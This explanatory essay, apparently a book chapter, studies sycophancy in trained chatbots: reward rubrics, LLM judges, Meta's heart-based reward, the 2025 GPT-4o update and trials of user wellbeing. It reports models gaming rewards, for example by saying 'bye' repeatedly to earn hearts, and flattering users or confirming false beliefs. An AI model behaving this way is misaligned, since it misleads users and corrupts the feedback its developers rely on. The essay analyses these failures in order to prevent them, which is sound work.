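*Help the user reach the goal behind the plan. If a flaw would defeat that goal, a good answer identifies it, explains it and suggests a next step. Praise that leaves out such a flaw scores 1. If the plan is sound, a good answer says so and does not invent problems. Harshness earns nothing.*

| Answer | Score for "be supportive" | Push in training | Score after rewording | Push in training |
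|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 5 | +1.37 | 1 | −0.98 |
| Explained correction | 2 | −0.39 | 5 | +1.37 |
| Bare dismissal | 1 | −0.98 | 2 | −0.39 |

The scores are invented, but the arithmetic shows that one line can completely reverse what the policy learns. GRPO can also give a judge's slight preference as much weight as a strong one. If seven answers score 3 and one scores 4, the advantage for that one is +2.65, the same as if it had scored 5 and the others 1.

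Without the sentence about sound plans, the policy could learn to find fault with everything. To check that the sentence works, the developer can give the judge the same plan with a price of $20 and see whether it now rates honest praise higher. Simply reversing the value would also be a mistake. In the experiment, the rubric that suppressed courtesy called for corrections "without softening language", which could teach a model to be rude.

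The new wording still relies on the judge detecting that 12 is less than 14. For training prompts that people have already examined, the developer can add a specific item, such as "states that each candle loses $2". Items this specific worked well in the medical rubrics.

### Choosing the principles and checking the judge

One advantage of written principles over a reward model fitted to ratings is that people can read them before training. Anyone who read the line about avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong" could object to it at once. If thousands of raters' choices favor responses that agree with the user, that preference is much harder to spot, and nobody has to defend it.

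But someone has to choose the principles, and a company that does so is deciding what millions of users would endorse. Opening the principles to debate helps only if critics can get them changed. A general principle can also hide a disagreement. People who disagree about moving an ageing father into a care home could all accept "respect the family's wellbeing", and the LLM judge would then decide each case for them.

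Wang and colleagues point out that a reward from an AI judge inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases, and that the policy can learn to produce answers that suit them. Judges given identical instructions also differ in strictness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three graders on preference data, and the default one flagged 42.1% of the answers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%.

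In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that such differences carry over into training. They trained the same model with five different judges on the medical and science rubrics, and test scores varied substantially depending on the judge alone. Averaging several judges did no better than using the best one. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly produced higher scores on both tests than using any one judge. This may work less well for advice, because judges can be confident in a shared bias, and the answers they disagree on may be the ones that involve a real conflict of values.

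Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, which can reintroduce momentary preferences. Suppose quick raters are shown two answers about a changing mole, one reassuring and one advising a doctor's visit, and prefer the reassuring one in 60% of pairs. A judge that always picks reassurance agrees with them 60% of the time, while one that always picks the advice to see a doctor agrees 40% of the time. A developer who selects the judge with the higher agreement will discard the better one, however carefully she wrote the principles.

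Gunjal and colleagues ran one test that didn't depend on anyone's first impression. They paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered copies, and LLM judges had to pick the approved answer. Rubrics helped judges of every size, and helped the smallest most. The test covers only the kinds of flaws that the researchers thought to introduce.

Guo and Wolfe's procedure also allows for human error. They wrote sample answers to each of their prompts, had people label each answer as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts. Where the two differed, they checked the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it and the human label for the error. If a developer finds that a rater labelled the mole question by choosing the kinder answer in ten seconds, the developer should correct the label rather than change the grader.

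## Using ordinary users' ratings and deciding whether to release

Once people are using a chatbot, its developer can also learn from their ratings, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji reaction. These labels are free and plentiful, and they concern questions that people really asked. Users also know what they wanted, which a paid rater often has to guess. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this case for Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, arguing that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities.

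### Who rates, when and about what

Most users rarely rate anything. On Meta AI, about one message in a thousand received a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a response. Many of the rest were good answers that users read without reacting to.

The few users who leave ratings may differ from the rest. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a chatbot's help with spreadsheets, and 80% with its relationship advice. Of the satisfied users, 1% rate the spreadsheet help and 3% rate the relationship advice, because they feel more grateful for it. Of the dissatisfied users, 2% leave a rating in both cases. With 1,000 users each, the spreadsheet help gets 8 thumbs up and 4 down (67% positive), and the relationship advice gets 24 up and 4 down (86%). The relationship advice appears to be better liked, although users were equally satisfied with both.

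Users also tend to rate an answer before they have acted on it. Han and colleagues found that people often used hearts to end a conversation warmly. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models become more sycophantic because users judge answers to their own prompts.

Finally, a paid rater usually compares two answers to the same prompt, while a user rates one. The user might give a heart because of that answer, something earlier in the conversation or the topic. To measure how much accuracy is lost without the comparison, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's public comparisons, randomly kept one answer from each pair and recorded only whether it had won. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But the labels still came from paid raters who had seen both answers, so the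 test doesn't show what happens when users choose whether to rate.

### A reward for hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. They used a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and counted responses without a heart as zeros. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Users whose share of responses with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. People who like a chatbot would probably both send hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes users return, or that users who return have benefited.

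The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
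| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people send hearts when they leave. The policy learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes in reply to a greeting. With a weight of 0.3, it sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. Per 100,000 responses, that version earned about 28 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" in about 2,080 more responses.

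Saying goodbye is a trivial way to raise the reward, and it appeared even though the researchers had checked for another, length. The reward barely depended on length (a correlation of 0.10), and average length hardly changed in training. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Helpfulness fell, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. Han and colleagues put the drops at 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The gap between scores is more informative. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

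The 95% interval for the gain at the lower weight runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can send many hearts, so a correct interval would probably be wider and might include zero.

Across ten earlier models, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The other checks are essential because the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones and would have allowed the release of the model that kept saying goodbye. It also penalised justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness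 score is already high, but did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

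OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, was more detailed. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

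An added signal can have this effect even if the main reward stays as good as before. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 0.3 above a flattering answer, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights or scores.)

| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Combined gap in favour of flattery | Odds of flattery multiply by (beta = 0.1) |
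|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.03 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.14 | 4.1 |

If two changes each moved 0.2 of the weight to the thumbs reward, training with either one alone would still make flattery rarer, but training with both would multiply the odds of flattery by about four. This fits OpenAI's report that each change looked beneficial when tested separately, and it shows why a developer has to test the combined model.

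OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

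Anyone using ChatGPT that weekend could see how the model behaved, but outsiders could not check the cause because OpenAI did not publish the A/B results, the reward weights or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI itself said that the changes "may have played a part" and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. The case is therefore strong evidence that a company can approve a sycophantic model because users like it, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings made the model sycophantic.

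OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, OpenAI said it was changing its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that.

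### High ratings for conversations that may harm the user

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar problem in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They consider a person disempowered if their beliefs about reality are false, or if their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. A single conversation rarely shows whether this has happened, so they mainly measured its potential to happen, in three forms:

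- *Reality distortion*: for example, the assistant confirms a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: for example, a user asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the assistant's verdict.
- *Action distortion*: for example, the assistant writes every message in a romance, and the user sends them unchanged.

Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of them (about one in 1,300), and the other two severe forms were rarer. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale. This is a loose standard, because a "mild" rating counts as matching a "moderate"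 one.

Sharma and colleagues then analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. They chart the shares but give no percentages in the discussion, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

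The ratings looked different when a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Where users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, the thumbs-up rate was well below average. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written and regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Where users had adopted a false belief, the thumbs-up rate stayed above average, and most showed no regret. So the ratings reflected harm mainly when the user had noticed it. This is partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs of harmful actions.

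In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations showed signs of harmful action and 0.048% showed signs of adopted false beliefs. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

None of this proves that users prefer being disempowered, because they chose whether to rate, rated whole conversations, and saw no alternative answer. People discussing a crisis may also rate more readily when they feel understood. The pattern was similar in every subject area, so differences between subjects such as relationship advice and coding don't fully explain it. But emotional involvement can also vary within a subject.

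Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering the user, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This reward model was less biased than the thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem. The grader was noisy and sometimes graded identical advice differently because one answer added "but you know best", so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

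### What happens after the first impression

Randomised trials can show whether an early rating predicts anything later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activations. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a relationship with the user, while the cold ones were formal and did none of this.

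| Warm versions compared with cold ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation (0–100) | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |

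A developer who tested these versions with a single conversation would have overestimated how much people liked warmth. But people still found the warm versions more engaging after a month, so asking them later how much they enjoyed the product would not have changed which version the developer chose. Asking how helpful it was would have been more informative, even on the first day, because people rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

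Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over time, they found the model less appealing but felt sadder when conversations ended. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would fit the description if both trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between versions is better evidence. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. But sadness at losing a companion isn't necessarily harmful, and there was no measurable difference in emotional or social health over the month.

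First impressions can also make a product look worse than it is. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later.

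About 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. Yet their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. The fact that people follow an assistant's advice therefore shows that it is influential, but not that it is useful. The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless either, because it had no group without a chatbot, and the benefits of a career decision may take longer than three weeks to appear.

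Trials like these need a comparison group throughout. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some had a version that used personal information, and the others had an ordinary one. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. If a company had given everyone the personalised version and compared the first day with the fifth, it would have attributed changes to personalisation that came mostly from repeated use.

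The developer also has to decide beforehand which changes would be good. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on a trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in a journal. The chatbot users ended up less committed to their career plans. That would be good for someone like Ruth, who was about to put her savings into an untested café, but bad for someone with a sound plan who had lost confidence.

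### A release check

A developer can combine early ratings with tests that don't depend on whether users are pleased. Each check below compares the new model with the one already in use.

| Check | Result that should stop the launch |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the user is right, wrong or undecided | The new model agrees or objects inappropriately more often |
| Counts of length, formatting and unusual words or phrases | A sharp rise with no benefit to users |
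| Hands-on testing by people who know the principles | A concern that no test has yet resolved |
| Expert review of a random sample of conversations | More serious errors, however highly users rated them |
| A survey of randomly chosen users two and four weeks later | More regret or harm than a limit set in advance, or too few replies to rule it out |

For the first check, a developer can use a grader that decides whether a claim deserves agreement before it scores the answer. The test needs enough prompts to distinguish a real increase from chance. Suppose the current model wrongly agrees on 5% of prompts and the new one on 8%. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about −2 to 8 points, so the increase could be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from about 1 to 5 points, and the developer should stop the launch.

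Developers can turn a tester's feeling that something is off into such a test. OpenAI could have collected the answers that bothered its testers, identified what those answers had in common, and counted how often each version behaved that way. Reading conversations can also reveal problems before a large trial. Akbulut and colleagues read conversations from a two-day pilot with 119 people, noticed that the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content, and changed its instructions.

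For the delayed survey, the developer should give the new model to a small random group, keep a similar group on the old one and contact people from both. If it waited for users to volunteer ratings, the results would again depend on who chooses to rate. The survey could ask whether people acted on the advice, how it turned out and whether they would want the same kind of answer again. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 10% to 12%, the developer would need about 3,800 replies per group. If one person in five replies, that means 19,000 invitations per group, which is manageable for a product with millions of users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a four-week wait would have fitted between them.

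In the experiments with simulated users, models harmed only the few users who rewarded them for doing so. If a new model does the same and everyone else is slightly happier with it, its average rating can still rise. The developer should therefore also look at separate results for conversations about health, money and relationships, and for users who seem to be in distress.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) shows parts of such a process in use. It offered adults on the Google Health App either a basic chatbot or one of two versions designed to prepare them for a medical appointment. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and satisfied, and independent clinicians judged those conversations more comprehensive and about as safe. The clinicians' review could catch a reassuring but wrong answer that a user liked.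 Users gave their ratings right after the conversation, so the ratings don't show whether the appointments went better.

It is harder to tell from outside whether a company lets such results block a launch. OpenAI promised in 2025 to test for sycophancy before each release, but the Model Spec test it published in 2026 does not score sycophancy separately. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with models that Anthropic had already released, and they recommend reward models that take users' empowerment into account.

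If the checks conflict, a higher thumbs-up rate should not offset a failure on another check, because users may approve of the behavior that caused the failure. Good results on the delayed survey should not override the experts' judgment either. Most of the Claude users who came to believe in a conspiracy still believed in it at the end of the conversation, and many would probably say in a survey that the assistant had helped them.
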